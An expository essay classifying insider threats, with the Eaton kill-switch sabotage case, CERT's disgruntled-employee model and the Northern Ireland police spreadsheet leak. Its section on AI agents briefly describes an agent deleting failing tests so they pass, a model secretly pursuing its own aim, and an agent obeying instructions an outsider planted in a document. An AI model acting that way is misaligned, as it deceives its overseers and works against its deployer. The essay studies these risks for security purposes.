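# Malicious, compromised, negligent and accidental insiders, and which of them a misaligned AI resembles

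## What an insider is and how security bodies sort insider incidents

In organizational security, an insider is anyone who has or had authorized access to an organization's important assets, including employees, contractors, suppliers' staff and former employees. The *Common Sense Guide to Managing Insider Risk* (Gardner, Horneman and colleagues, 2021) lists these assets as people, information, technology and buildings. An insider threat is the potential for an insider to use that access, maliciously or unintentionally, in a way that harms the organization. Insider risk is the likelihood of such harm together with its severity.

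Insider threats have their own literature because most defenses, such as firewalls, intrusion detection and door badges, exist mainly to keep strangers out. An insider is already past them. *Common Sense Guide to Mitigating Insider Threats* (Silowash, Cappelli and colleagues, 2012) notes that insiders also often know which policies nobody enforces and which systems have exploitable flaws.

Insiders cause harm in very different ways. One person plants destructive code out of anger, another leaves a laptop in a car, another types the wrong address, and another gives a password to a caller who claims to work for the help desk. Security practitioners sort these cases because the remedy for one does little for the next. The categories now matter for AI systems too, because organizations give these systems access they used to give only to staff, and some of the systems have acted against the organizations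 that run them. Whether any of the categories, particularly the malicious insider, fits such a system depends on how security bodies define them, and their definitions differ.

### How mistakes entered CERT's definition

Much of the vocabulary comes from CERT, a program at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute that has studied insider incidents since 2001. It began by working with the US Secret Service to collect 150 cases of malicious insider activity in American critical infrastructure from 1996 to 2002. The first edition of the *Common Sense Guide*, in 2005, recommended twelve practices that would have prevented or detected those incidents. The 2006 edition sorted cases into fraud, theft of confidential information and sabotage, and the 2009 edition drew on about 100 more cases from 2003 to 2007. All of this work concerned people who had abused their access on purpose.

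By the fourth edition of CERT's guide, in 2012, the database had passed 700 cases. Silowash and colleagues list five patterns of insider behavior (theft of intellectual property, IT sabotage, fraud, espionage and accidental threats) but cover only theft, sabotage and fraud. Their statistics come from 371 cases that had gone through the courts and ended in a finding of guilt, and exclude espionage and accidental damage. Yet the guide also cites a 2011 survey in which unintentional exposure of private or sensitive data ranked among the most common insider incidents. The guide leaves out accidents because of the kind of case CERT had been collecting, not because anyone had shown that accidents were rare.

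CERT published a study of unintentional insiders in 2013, and by 2021 the definition of an insider threat had widened. Gardner and colleagues describe a person using access "either maliciously or unintentionally", wording they credit to a 2017 text, and add that the definition now also covers workplace violence. The guide's title changed from "Prevention and Detection of Insider Threats" in the early editions to "Mitigating" them in 2012 and "Managing Insider Risk" in 2021. Gardner and colleagues explain that they made the last change because no organization can afford to prevent every incident, so it has to decide which assets it must protect and how much loss it will accept elsewhere. This approach suits mistakes better than the older one did, because a company can't deter a typing error but can estimate how often one will happen and what it will cost.

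Silowash and colleagues (2012) define a malicious insider as a current or former employee, contractor or business partner who "intentionally exceeded or intentionally used" authorized access in a way that damaged the confidentiality, integrity or availability of the organization's information. This definition requires the use of access to be intentional, but not the damage. Read literally, it covers an employee who deliberately copies a database to finish a job at home and then loses the copy, though most people would call that employee careless. Below, "malicious insider" means an insider who intends to harm the organization or to profit at its expense.

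### Other definitions, and two ways of sorting

CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, defines an insider in *Defining Insider Threats* as any person who has or had authorized access to an organization's resources, or knowledge of them. This is slightly broader than CERT's definition, since someone who knows the pricing strategy counts even without a login. The threat is that an insider will use authorized access, "wittingly or unwittingly", to do harm. The National Insider Threat Task Force, which sets standards for insider-threat programs in US federal agencies, also uses "wittingly or unwittingly", but its definition concerns harm to national security. Both bodies therefore treat a person who has no idea that anything is wrong as a possible insider threat. They use "threat" to mean what could happen to the organization, whatever the insider's state of mind, though in ordinary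 speech the word suggests a threatening person.

CERT and CISA classify insider incidents differently. CERT sorts its scenarios mainly by the act: theft of intellectual property, IT sabotage, fraud, misuse of authorized access, national security espionage, workplace violence, and a single category for unintentional incidents. CISA also lists acts, but it defines its types of threat mainly by the insider's state of mind. It divides unintentional threats into negligence, where the insider generally knows the policy and ignores it, and accident, where the insider makes a mistake. Intentional threats are actions taken to harm the organization for personal benefit or out of a grievance. Collusive threats are a subset of these in which an insider works with an outsider. CISA also has a separate category for third-party threats, which come from contractors and vendors. This category is based on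 employment, so it overlaps with the others, since a contractor can also be careless or malicious.

Companies that sell or write about security commonly use a shorter scheme of malicious, negligent and compromised insiders. IBM's *What are insider threats?* is a typical example. A compromised insider is one whose credentials, account or actions an outsider controls through theft or deception. CISA has no such type. The industry scheme has no separate type for honest mistakes, so IBM classes a misaddressed email as negligence, while CISA classes it as an accident.

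The disagreement is clearest with phishing, the use of fraudulent messages to trick a reader into giving up a password or opening a malicious file. CISA classes an employee's click on a phishing link as an accident, while IBM classes falling for a phishing attack as negligence. If the attacker then uses the stolen password, much of the industry would call the employee a compromised insider, and others would say that no insider was involved.

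### The categories and the questions that separate them

Five categories are enough for the human cases, with "unintentional insider" as the umbrella term for negligent and accidental insiders. A recruited insider knowingly acts for an outsider, for money or under pressure, and corresponds to CISA's collusive threat. CERT had noticed such insiders by 2012, when Silowash and colleagues wrote that outsiders, including organized crime and foreign governments, had recruited many of the insiders who stole or altered information.

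| Category | Example | Knew the rule? | Meant harm? | Who was in control? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious insider | A contractor who is losing his job hides code that will erase the company's servers | Yes | Yes | The insider |
| Recruited insider | A clerk sells customer records to a fraud ring that approached her | Yes | Yes, or accepted it for the reward or under pressure | The insider, on an outsider's behalf |
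| Negligent insider | An employee keeps dismissing the prompt to install a security patch | Yes, or the risk was obvious | No | The insider |
| Accidental insider | An employee mistypes an address and sends a confidential document to a competitor | Did not knowingly break one | No | The insider |
| Compromised insider | A thief tricks an employee out of her password and logs in under her name | Usually beside the point | No | The outsider |

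The contractor example comes from a real case. A mortgage company told a contract programmer and Unix engineer that it was ending his contract because of a scripting error, but let him finish the workday. He used the time to hide a logic bomb, code that stays inactive until a set time, in a script the company trusted. It would have turned off monitoring alerts, deleted the administrator passwords on 4,000 servers and erased their data, including backups. He had set it to run three months later, but another engineer found it five days after he left. All three questions are easy to answer in this case. He knew he wasn't allowed to do it, he intended the damage, and nobody else was directing him.

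Many cases are harder to sort. Verizon's annual study of security incidents, the *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*, gives the example of an employee who emails company data to a personal account in order to work from home. She knowingly breaks the rule, but she does it to get her work done, so she is negligent by the questions in the table. Verizon, however, files the case under "Privilege Misuse", along with employees who steal data to sell it.

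According to Verizon, North Korean IT workers have used stolen identities and accomplices' "laptop farms" to get remote jobs at companies in many industries. Verizon estimates, with considerable uncertainty, that they number in the low thousands. Some employers were surprised to learn that these workers were among their best recent hires. Most of the activity Verizon could document was aimed at collecting salaries. Such a worker meets the definition of an insider because the employer gives him real access, but unlike an employee recruited by an outsider, he was already acting for someone else when he was hired.

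Only an investigation can answer the three questions, and it usually does so late. Insider breaches are hard to catch as they happen because, as Verizon notes, the person is often using access that the employer granted for the job. The log entry for a file copied out of malice looks the same as one for a file copied for weekend work. Investigators have to establish intent from other evidence, such as messages, payments, a resignation letter or a history of complaints.

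The answers matter because the countermeasures differ so much. To catch employees who are about to leave with data, Verizon recommends a simple review of recent activity whenever someone with access to sensitive material resigns or loses their job, and reports that this has caught numerous breaches. Such a review would not prevent a misaddressed mass mailing, but tighter limits on who can reach the data would help, as would software that intercepts it on the way out. The standard advice against stolen passwords is to use multifactor authentication, which requires something besides the password, and to close dormant accounts. None of these measures depends on whether the person was angry, though anger is sometimes the only warning an employer gets that an employee may take data.

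### Why the counts disagree

Figures for how common each category is look incompatible, mostly because security bodies collect different data.

CERT has collected more than 3,000 insider incidents over twenty years. It includes a case only if a court convicted the perpetrator or found them liable in a criminal or civil action, and only if the matter became public. Gardner and colleagues defend this rule because it yields known and agreed-on incidents, in a field where companies guard their data and surveys run into sensitivities about personal information. The rule is reasonable for studying how deliberate insiders behave, but it makes the repository nearly useless for estimating how common each kind of incident is. Cases seldom reach court when a clerk attaches the wrong spreadsheet, someone steals an employee's password, or an employer quietly lets a malicious insider go. CERT places each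 case on a scale from malicious to unintentional, and the repository does hold some unintentional cases, but the entry rule excludes most of them. A high share of fraud or sabotage in CERT's data is therefore not evidence that most insiders are malicious.

The best-known industry figures come from the Ponemon Institute, a research firm, whose study is now in its seventh round. For Ponemon Institute's *2026 Cost of Insider Risks* (2026), researchers interviewed 8,750 IT and security practitioners at 354 organizations and analyzed 7,490 incidents. Negligence accounted for 53 percent of incidents, malicious or criminal insiders for 27 percent, and credential theft for 20 percent. In yearly cost per organization, that came to $10.3 million for negligence, $4.7 million for malicious insiders and $4.5 million for credential theft, or $19.5 million altogether. (One sentence in Ponemon's own summary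 words the $4.7 million and $4.5 million as costs per incident; Help Net Security's *The $19.5 million insider risk problem* gives them, correctly, as annual.)

The cost of a single incident varies much less, averaging $747,107 for negligence, $742,125 for a malicious insider and $842,462 for credential theft. Negligence costs the most in total because it causes more incidents, about 13.8 a year per organization against 6.3 for malicious insiders and 5.3 for credential theft. These averages don't support the popular view that a malicious insider does far more damage per incident than a negligent one, though an average can hide a few catastrophes.

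There are three reasons to be cautious about Ponemon's numbers. DTEX, the security vendor that sponsored the study, has an interest in large figures for insider risk. Every organization in the sample had already suffered at least one material insider event, so the study cannot show how common such events are among organizations in general. The categories are also broader than their names suggest. The negligent group includes people who ignored warnings and, in an example from Infosecurity Magazine's *Cost of Insider Incidents Surges 20% to Nearly $20m*, people who pressed the wrong button, so it combines the table's negligent and accidental insiders. The credential group consists of attacks by outsiders who impersonate staff, which Ponemon counts as insider incidents because the attacker operates through an employee's account.

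Verizon makes the opposite choice and counts a thief with a stolen password as an external actor. In the pattern it calls "Basic Web Application Attacks", where stolen credentials are the leading method, all the perpetrators are external. Verizon also counts former employees as external, although CERT and CISA both count them as insiders. Verizon's 2026 report covers more than 22,000 breaches between November 2024 and October 2025, where a breach is a confirmed disclosure of data to someone unauthorized. Outsiders were behind 88 percent of them, and internal actors appeared in 12 percent, down from 18 percent the year before.

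This decision changes the classification of many cases. Credential abuse occurred at some point in 39 percent of the breaches that Verizon does not attribute to error or misuse. Some of those passwords will have been guessed or taken from old leaks rather than obtained from deceived employees. But depending on how an analyst classifies the deceived employees, compromised insiders are either one of the largest categories or not a category at all.

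Within the internal group, Verizon counts 1,750 breaches from what it calls miscellaneous errors and 766 from privilege misuse. These are 8 and 3 percent of all breaches, down from 12 and 7 percent in the 2025 edition. Over the same period, Verizon increased its bulk collection of data on public extortion campaigns and ransomware, which adds external breaches and shrinks every other share. It also attributes part of the decline in misuse to changes in which organizations contribute data. The lower shares therefore don't show that staff have become more careful or more honest.

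Misuse is not always malicious, either. Verizon gives convenience as the motive in 60 percent of misuse breaches, money in 33 percent, and espionage and grudges in 4 percent each. If those shares hold for all 766, only about 300 breaches, a little over 1 percent of the total, had a motive other than convenience. The breach count also leaves out some deliberate insiders, because sabotage often involves no disclosure of data. Verizon would class an administrator's wiping of a server as an incident but not a breach, and 375 of the 1,141 misuse incidents involved no confirmed disclosure.

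The two sources roughly agree on the ratio of unintentional to malicious incidents. Ponemon finds about two negligent or mistaken incidents for every malicious one, and Verizon finds a little over two errors for every case of misuse. Counting Verizon's convenience cases as unintentional would raise its ratio to about seven to one. Both sources probably still understate malice somewhat, because mistakes tend to come to light by themselves. Verizon describes customers who search for their own names and find their private records on a public server. A thief who copies files with valid access leaves nothing in public view, and may be working for a competitor before anyone looks.

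### AI agents and misalignment

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools to take actions, such as running code or sending email, unlike a chatbot that only produces text for a person to use or ignore. Given a task and a set of permissions, an agent works out the steps and carries them out, sometimes over hours and with nobody watching each one. The deployer is the organization that puts a model to work and gives it access, and it is often a different company from the developer that trained the model.

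An AI agent has the same kind of access as a person. It signs in through an account with permissions, and logs record what it does. Verizon, in discussing the excessive permissions it finds in cloud systems, advises special attention to service and machine accounts, which belong to software, because AI agents are likely to use them. An agent with such an account has authorized access to critical assets, which is the core of every definition above. But CERT's definition refers to an "individual" and CISA's to "any person", and neither mentions AI systems.

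Insider statistics already include a different AI problem called "shadow AI", which is employees' use of AI services that their employer has not approved. Verizon ranks it as the third most common non-malicious insider action in its data on blocked or flagged transfers. Employees paste source code into these services more often than any other material. The insider in these cases is the employee, who is generally negligent, and the AI system only receives the data.

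A misaligned AI is a model whose goals or behavior depart from what its developer or deployer intended. For example, an agent asked to make software pass its tests might delete the tests that fail. The agent does something its deployer did not want while carrying out the deployer's request, though nobody has stolen its credentials and no component has failed. The term also covers much more alarming cases, up to a model that secretly pursues its own aim, so calling a system misaligned does not settle whether anything like malice is present. An agent that follows instructions an outsider has planted in a document is closer to the compromised insider, and may have no aim of its own that conflicts with the deployer's.

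Of the three questions, the one about the rule is the easiest to answer for an AI agent, because investigators can often read the instructions it received. Control is harder to establish, because a developer, a deployer and sometimes an outsider have all shaped what the agent does. Researchers disagree most about whether the agent meant harm, and investigators can't look for a grudge, a bank transfer or a resignation letter as evidence.

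## Sabotage: the Eaton developer and CERT's model of the disgruntled employee

Davis Lu joined the power management company Eaton as a software developer in 2007. In 2018 a reorganization reduced his responsibilities and his system access. He then wrote code that crashed Eaton's servers and later locked out thousands of its staff, and in 2025 a federal jury convicted him. Lu is an unusually clear example of a malicious insider, since he knew the rules, meant the damage and took no direction from an outsider. With one gap, his case also follows a sequence that CERT had drawn from older sabotage cases, in which a grievance at work grows into an attack through stages that colleagues could have noticed.

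### What Lu did

The sabotage followed the loss of status. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Who Deployed "Kill Switch" Code on Employer's Network*, a press release from the day of the sentencing, it began after the 2018 realignment. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reports that prosecutors dated the malicious code to 2018 and 2019. The first effect with a firm date came on August 4, 2019, when Eaton's production servers crashed and employees could not log in.

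Some of Lu's code ran endless loops that used up a server's capacity until the server hung or crashed. Some deleted his coworkers' profile files. The most destructive piece checked whether Lu's own account was still active in Active Directory, the system a company uses to manage staff accounts and control who may log in. If his account was ever disabled, the code would lock out everyone else.

Eaton disabled the account on September 9, 2019, which automatically triggered the lockout and affected thousands of users around the world. The prosecutors' press releases differ on what happened to Lu that day. According to the release from Washington, Eaton placed him on leave and asked for his laptop. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Sentenced to Prison for Deploying Destructive Computer Code*, which prosecutors in Ohio issued a day later, Eaton dismissed him. Leave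 is more likely, because both releases date the end of his employment to October.

Eaton found the code by investigating the August crash. According to a court filing described in *Developer gets 4 years for activating network "kill switch"* (Belanger, 2025), investigators traced the endless loops to a computer running under Lu's user ID, and from there to a server that only he could access, which held the rest of the malicious code.

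The two sides disputed the size of the loss. The Justice Department put it at hundreds of thousands of dollars. Security Boulevard's *Developer Sentenced to Four Years for Sabotaging Employer's Systems* (2025) reports that Eaton's investigators put it above $360,000 and that removing the code took more than a year. Lu's lawyers put it below $5,000, according to ZME Science. The $5,000 figure matters legally because a loss of that size is one of the thresholds that make this offense a serious felony under US computer crime law. Damage to ten or more computers is another. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Software developer charged with damaging the computer system of a Cleveland company*, which summarizes the April 2021 indictment, lists both.

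### How prosecutors showed intent

An infinite loop that crashes a server is usually a bug, so prosecutors needed evidence that Lu intended the crash. Much of it came from the names he gave his programs. He called the lockout program "IsDLEnabledinAD", which the Justice Department reads as "Is Davis Lu enabled in Active Directory". He called two others "Hakai", Japanese for destruction, and "HunShui", Chinese for sleep or lethargy. His search history showed that he had looked up how to gain higher privileges on a system, hide running processes and delete files quickly. On the day Eaton asked for his laptop, he deleted encrypted data and ran a command that made it forensically unrecoverable.

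Some of this evidence is stronger than the rest. Developers look up privileges and hidden processes for ordinary reasons, and a programmer might give a harmless tool a grim name as a joke. The deletions are stronger evidence against him, though an innocent employee might also clear private files from a machine before handing it in. The account check is much harder to explain away, because software that locks out a whole company when one developer's account closes serves no business purpose. The check could only benefit, or avenge, the person it named.

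Lu went to trial and testified. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Texas Man Convicted of Sabotaging his Employer's Computer Systems and Deleting Data* reports that the jury convicted him after six days, on March 7, 2025, of intentionally damaging protected computers, which carries up to ten years in prison. Prosecutors later accused him of perjury in his testimony. Lu asked for a new trial, arguing that prosecutors had "ambushed" him with evidence. Salvatore (2025), in *Coder Who Claimed Evidence 'Ambush' Can't Get New Trial*, reports that the judge refused in July because the evidence was not material. Lu then asked for a sentence of eighteen months. On August 21, 2025, almost six years after the lockout, Judge Pamela Barker sentenced him to four years in prison and three years of supervised release.

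### The CERT and Secret Service study of sabotage

Two decades before Lu was sentenced, CERT and the US Secret Service published a study of people like him. *Insider Threat Study* (Keeney, Kowalski and colleagues, 2005) examined 49 incidents between 1996 and 2002 in which an insider at an American organization in a critical infrastructure sector set out to sabotage the organization or harm a particular person in it. The researchers worked backward in each case from the damage to the insider's earlier conduct, recording what he had done, what had happened to him at work, who had noticed and how he had got into the systems.

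The main percentages are set beside Lu's case here.

| Finding | Share of insiders or incidents | Lu |
|---|---|---|
| Held a technical job | 86% | Yes |
| A particular event, or a series of them, set off the attack | 92% | Yes, the 2018 realignment, then the leave or dismissal |
| Revenge was at least part of the motive | 84% | Prosecutors tied the sabotage to his reduced role |
| Behaved at work in a way that caused concern beforehand | 80% | Nothing in the Justice Department's releases |
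| Planned the attack in advance | 62% | Yes |
| Had already left the organization when attacking | 59% | No, he was still employed |

Dismissal was the most common trigger, at 47 percent, followed by a dispute with the employer (20 percent) and a demotion or transfer (13 percent). Ninety percent of these insiders received system administrator or other privileged access when they were hired, but only 43 percent still had authorized access at the time of the attack. The others got in through colleagues' accounts, shared passwords or hidden accounts they had set up earlier.

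Each of the 49 incidents changes a percentage by about two points, so small differences between these percentages aren't meaningful. Most of the incidents also took place before companies moved their systems to cloud providers, and the share of attackers who got in after leaving their jobs may be lower now that many employers close accounts automatically. The finding about grievance is less likely to be out of date, because it doesn't depend on technology.

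### From disappointment to attack

CERT turned these findings into a causal model, which Moore, Cappelli and Trzeciak (2008) set out in *The "Big Picture" of Insider IT Sabotage Across U.S. Critical Infrastructures*. The model begins with an expectation that the employer does not meet. The employee may have expected a promotion, a bonus, or to keep a freedom he has always had, such as running the network as he likes. The expectation need not be reasonable, since an employee can resent losing a privilege he should never have had.

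A triggering event then brings the disappointment to a head. A new supervisor arrives and enforces the rules, a rival gets the job, or the company announces a reorganization. The employee becomes disgruntled, which in the model means a lasting sense of grievance against the organization, and the grievance begins to show in behavioral precursors such as arguments with coworkers, lateness, missed work or a drop in performance. (A precursor is an observable act or event that tends to come before an insider attack.)

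Managers usually respond to bad behavior with a sanction, which creates a feedback loop in CERT's model. A reprimand may stop the behavior, but it may also strike the employee as another injustice and deepen the grievance that caused it. Moore, Cappelli and Trzeciak argue that a sanction is itself a stressful event, and that an employer that has just disciplined or demoted someone with administrator rights has reason to look more closely at what that person does on the systems. They do not conclude that employers should tolerate misconduct.

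The technical precursors come next, as the insider prepares for the attack by setting up an account nobody else knows about, installing a remote access tool, planting code, turning off logging or skipping the backups. CERT calls the hidden accounts and tools "unknown access paths", and they explain how so many of the saboteurs got in after their authorized access had ended. The attack often follows dismissal, when the insider has little left to lose and the access paths are ready.

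In a second loop, an employer that trusts its staff monitors them less and so detects fewer precursors. It then concludes that its trust was justified and monitors even less. CERT's researchers call this the trust trap. A long-serving administrator is especially likely to benefit from the reduced monitoring, and Lu had been at Eaton for over a decade when his role shrank.

His case fits the technical half of the model closely. He prepared code in advance on a server that nobody else could see into, and he set the most harmful part to run when the event he expected occurred. The behavioral half is missing from the public record. The Justice Department infers his grievance from the timing of the realignment and describes no quarrels, complaints or warnings. Coworkers may have noticed something that never became evidence, or Lu may have kept his resentment to himself, as some insiders do. If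 he did, a manager watching his conduct would have learned nothing, but a second administrator looking at that server could have found the code.

Most of the sequence also depends on a person having a career that can disappoint them, but the technical precursors don't. A hidden account or an unapproved script is the same kind of evidence whether a resentful developer or an AI agent created it.

### Shaw and Sellers's critical path

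Eric Shaw, a clinical psychologist who had worked with CERT, and Laura Sellers give the employee's history and the employer's conduct as much weight as the grievance. Their paper *Application of the Critical-Path Method to Evaluate Insider Risks* (2015) describes four things that accumulate before a hostile act. The employee brings predispositions to the job, such as a psychiatric condition, poor social skills, a history of breaking rules or ties to people who pose a risk. Personal, professional or financial stressors follow. The employee then shows concerning behavior, and the organization handles it badly.

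The last element makes the critical path different from a profile of a dangerous person. An organization can ignore the behavior, investigate it carelessly, or dismiss the employee abruptly without considering what he might do next, and each of these responses moves him further along the path. Shaw and Sellers's account therefore gives an employer several points at which to intervene, even when it cannot change the employee's predispositions and stressors. Help with a debt, a transfer away from a hated supervisor, or a carefully planned dismissal could each interrupt the sequence.

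Predispositions are the hardest part of CERT's model to use. US disability law restricts what employers may ask about health, and many people with a psychiatric diagnosis or an awkward manner never harm anyone. An employer that treated these traits as warnings would mistreat far more people than it caught. Employers would do better to start with the organization's own conduct, which managers can review without looking into anyone's medical history.

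The public record contains little about Lu's predispositions. Eaton's realignment reduced his access but left him in control of a server that nobody else could enter. A company that takes away part of a person's authority may give them a grievance, so it needs to know what authority they still have.

### The responses that suit a saboteur

Each stage of the model suggests a countermeasure. Managers and security staff can watch for precursors, and this works best when they share what they see. The personnel department may know about a demotion, a supervisor about an outburst and an administrator about a new remote-access tool, but none of these events looks alarming alone. CERT recommends closer technical monitoring of privileged staff around events such as a demotion or a resignation, partly because monitoring everyone that closely would overwhelm the people who read the logs.

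Separation of duties means no one can complete a dangerous action alone. For software, this usually means that a second developer has to approve code before it runs on live systems, and that at least two people administer every server. These rules would have made Lu's plan much harder, though a determined developer may still get a harmful change past a colleague who is busy or trusting. They also take time every day, and small companies with one administrator can't follow them.

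The 43 percent figure shows why the standard advice is to remove access at dismissal. Ibrahimshah Shahulhameed, a contractor for Toyota, lost his job on the evening of August 23, 2012, and a few hours later an attack disabled several of Toyota's servers, as Boggs (2015) recounts for a federal appeals court in *USA v. Ibrahimshah Shahulhameed*. An employer can remove that interval by closing the account before the dismissal conversation ends.

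At Eaton, however, closing Lu's account set off the damage, because he had anticipated the standard response and made it the trigger. The contract programmer at the mortgage company had used a date instead, which gave a colleague time to find his script. Lu's trigger left no such time. So before an employer disables the login of someone with privileged access, someone else should review the code and scheduled jobs that person controls, look for anything that depends on the account, and make sure the company can get back into its systems if the directory fails.

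Prosecution comes last, and it suits malicious insiders best, because only they made a choice that the threat of prison might have changed. That threat probably has the least effect on the people CERT describes, who are angry and often believe that nobody will trace the attack to them. Prosecution is also slow. Eaton's staff had to preserve evidence and wait years for a verdict, and the company's failure became public in the meantime.

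### Does better treatment reduce the risk?

All of these measures constrain or punish the employee, but CERT has also studied whether employers could prevent the grievance. In *The Critical Role of Positive Incentives for Reducing Insider Threats*, Moore, Savinda and colleagues (2016) looked at employees' engagement with their jobs, their connection to coworkers and, above all, perceived organizational support. This is a term from organizational psychology for how much employees believe their employer values their contribution and cares about their well-being. In a small exploratory survey of organizations, greater perceived support was associated with less insider misbehavior.

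The argument for acting on this is that heavy surveillance may make employees feel that their employer does not trust them, and so increase the resentment it is meant to detect. Moore, Savinda and colleagues propose balancing the usual controls with fair treatment, help with problems and recognition.

A correlation of this kind has several possible explanations. Support may reduce misbehavior, but a lot of misbehavior may also make an organization stricter and less generous. Competent management could produce both happier staff and tighter security. Employers that treat staff well may also investigate them less and so record fewer incidents. A survey taken at one time cannot separate these explanations, and a comparison between organizations cannot show that the unsupported employees are the ones who misbehave.

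*Employee Theft as a Reaction to Underpayment Inequity* (1990), a field study by the management researcher Jerald Greenberg, is better evidence of cause. It followed a company that cut pay by 15 percent for ten weeks at two of its manufacturing plants after losing contracts. Managers explained the cut fully and with evident regret at one plant, and gave a short, uninformative account at the other. Theft rose at both, but much more where the explanation was poor, and there was no such rise at a third plant where pay was not cut. The cuts and explanations came before the rise in theft, so the theft could not have caused them. The study covered only three plants and concerned pilfering by factory workers, which is very different from a developer planting code, but it does support CERT's view that how managers handle an unwelcome decision affects what employees do about it.

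### What a model built from attackers leaves out

Critics of this approach object that CERT and the Secret Service studied people who had already attacked, and that CERT's repository of court cases has the same limitation. Such data can be used to estimate how many saboteurs had a grievance, but not how many people with a grievance become saboteurs. A reorganization at any large company disappoints hundreds of people. Some of them argue, arrive late and do worse work for a while, but nearly all recover or find another job. Because saboteurs are so rare, even a sign that most of them share will appear mainly in innocent people.

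Hindsight makes the problem worse, because once investigators know who did it, they ask his coworkers about his behavior, and the coworkers remember an outburst they would otherwise have forgotten. An obvious grudge also leads investigators to a suspect, so saboteurs who hid their resentment may be underrepresented among those who were caught. Both effects would push the 80 percent figure upward. Investigators identified Lu through his code, and if the gap in his record is real, he was one of the saboteurs who showed no obvious grudge.

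CERT's defenders can reply that the model is meant to guide attention, not to determine guilt. When someone has just lost a position and still controls critical systems, it is reasonable to review that access, and the review does the person little harm if nothing is wrong. This argument justifies reviewing accounts after a demotion, but not disciplining someone for seeming bitter.

The objection applies less to the technical precursors than to the behavioral ones. A sign is informative to the extent that attackers show it more often than other people do. Plenty of loyal employees complain about a reorganization, but very few write a program that shuts down the company's systems when their own account is closed. Some technical signs, such as an undocumented script or an old remote-access tool, are nearly as ambiguous as a bad mood, because administrators often create them for convenience.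 To measure how ambiguous these signs are, researchers would need the same records for ordinary staff that CERT has for convicted saboteurs, but employers seldom share them.

Several of the countermeasures don't require anyone to guess who is disgruntled. A second reviewer reads everybody's code, and an employer can close every departing employee's account on the same schedule. If Eaton had required two administrators on each server, it would not have needed to know how Lu felt about the realignment.

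## Honest error: the Northern Ireland police spreadsheet

On August 8, 2023, the Police Service of Northern Ireland (PSNI) answered a routine request for staffing figures with a spreadsheet that also listed its entire workforce of 9,483 people. The employees who handled the file were accidental insiders. Unlike Davis Lu at Eaton, they meant no harm, and none of them knew the file contained the list. Two investigations reconstructed what happened. *Protecting From Within* (Vickers-Pearson, 2023) reports the findings of an independent review that the PSNI commissioned jointly with its oversight board. The *Penalty Notice* (2024) sets out the findings of the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator.

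### How the file reached the public

The request came on August 3 through WhatDoTheyKnow, a website where anyone can send freedom-of-information requests to public bodies and read the replies. The requester asked how many officers the PSNI had at each rank, how many staff it had at each grade, and how many of them held their posts temporarily. Answering required totals but no names.

The PSNI's information branch passed the request to human resources, where an employee opened an Excel file downloaded from the personnel system. Its single worksheet had 32 columns, including each person's surname, initials, rank, role, service number, department and location. The employee built a summary table and put the answer on a new worksheet in the same file. A colleague then had to delete everything except the answer.

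Excel shows worksheets as tabs along the bottom of the window. When there are too many to fit, it shows three dots in place of the rest. While deleting tabs, the colleague scrolled the row sideways, which pushed the personnel data out of view. Other work then interrupted the job for five to ten minutes. On returning, the colleague deleted the tabs still on screen, saw only the answer remaining and did not remember that there had been another worksheet. The colleague also didn't know what the three dots meant.

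Four more people or teams handled the reply on or before the day of its release. The steps below follow Vickers-Pearson, who separates some steps that the ICO attributes to one person.

| Who | What they did | Why they missed the worksheet |
|---|---|---|
| Human resources employee, August 7 | Checked the formatting and the answer, and deleted the other tabs | The tab had scrolled out of sight, and an interruption came halfway through |
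| Head of workforce planning, August 8 | Checked that the figures were accurate and relevant | Inspected only the visible tab |
| First information officer, August 8 | Checked that the reply was complete and that nobody had identified any harm in releasing it | Nothing in the procedure asked about extra worksheets |
| Second information officer, August 8 | Renamed the file, changed its fonts and colors, and published it | Did not notice the dots or did not know what they meant |
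| Communications staff, August 8 | Looked at the reply before release because the press might take an interest | Did not notice the dots or did not know what they meant |

The second information officer first tried to paste the figures into the reply letter, but the letter template's formatting prevented it. If the paste had worked, the spreadsheet would probably not have been published. The officer instead attached the whole file and published it at 14:31. Police officers noticed the names and raised the alarm at about 16:10, and the website hid the file at 16:51.

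### Why repeated checks failed

Unlike Eaton, the PSNI had plenty of second readers, but they all looked at the same tab and were checking other things. The checklist for information officers asked whether they had double-checked the requester's contact details. The checklist for their team leaders, who did not see this reply, covered legal exemptions and spelling. According to the ICO, neither the checklists nor the training mentioned hidden data. The PSNI had no guidance on using Excel, although its staff relied heavily on the program because of the personnel system's limitations. Vickers-Pearson found that the organization assumed everyone already knew how to use it.

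Excel's Document Inspector, the most obvious technical check, searches a file for hidden content, but the ICO notes that it would not have flagged this worksheet either, because the worksheet was out of view rather than formally hidden. Saving the answer as a CSV file, a plain text format that holds only one worksheet, would have excluded the personnel data.

Vickers-Pearson identifies another missed opportunity. The personnel system's instructions required staff to put a security marking on every download, but nobody had marked this one. With a marking and better data-loss software, which blocks sensitive files from being sent out, the PSNI's systems could have held the attachment until a security specialist checked it. The instructions still referred to a marking scheme that the government had retired in 2013, and many staff believed that documents needed a marking only when emailed.

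The procedure had also seemed to work. The review team looked at thousands of replies published over two years and found the process largely free of breaches. Managers who judged it by that record would have had little reason to change it.

They did have warnings from outside. The ICO had published advice about hidden data in 2013 and a detailed guide in 2018. It had also fined a London council £70,000 in 2013, a hospital trust £185,000 in 2016 and another London council £120,000 in 2018 for similar spreadsheet failures. In June 2023, seven weeks before the disclosure, a national police unit emailed every force to warn that an Excel file can contain more worksheets than the visible tabs. The PSNI forwarded the email to its information officers without telling them to act on it.

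### The harm and the fine

The leaked staff list was more dangerous for the PSNI than it would have been for most organizations, because dissident republicans, small armed groups that reject the 1998 peace agreement, still try to kill police officers. They had shot a senior detective, John Caldwell, that February. Many officers hide their occupation from friends and even relatives, and some Catholic officers face a particular threat. The file contained no home addresses, but it showed who worked in intelligence, in some cases in units marked "secret". Within a week the PSNI said it was confident that dissident republicans had the list.

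By October the PSNI's threat-assessment group had received about 4,000 referrals from worried staff, including more than 800 duplicates. More than 6,000 people brought claims for damages. Officers told the ICO that they were sleeping badly, had stopped visiting their parents or had paid for cameras at home, and one had taken a lower-paid job outside the police. The ICO saw no evidence that anyone had been physically attacked because of the disclosure. A senior officer estimated the cost to the PSNI at £24 million to £37 million.

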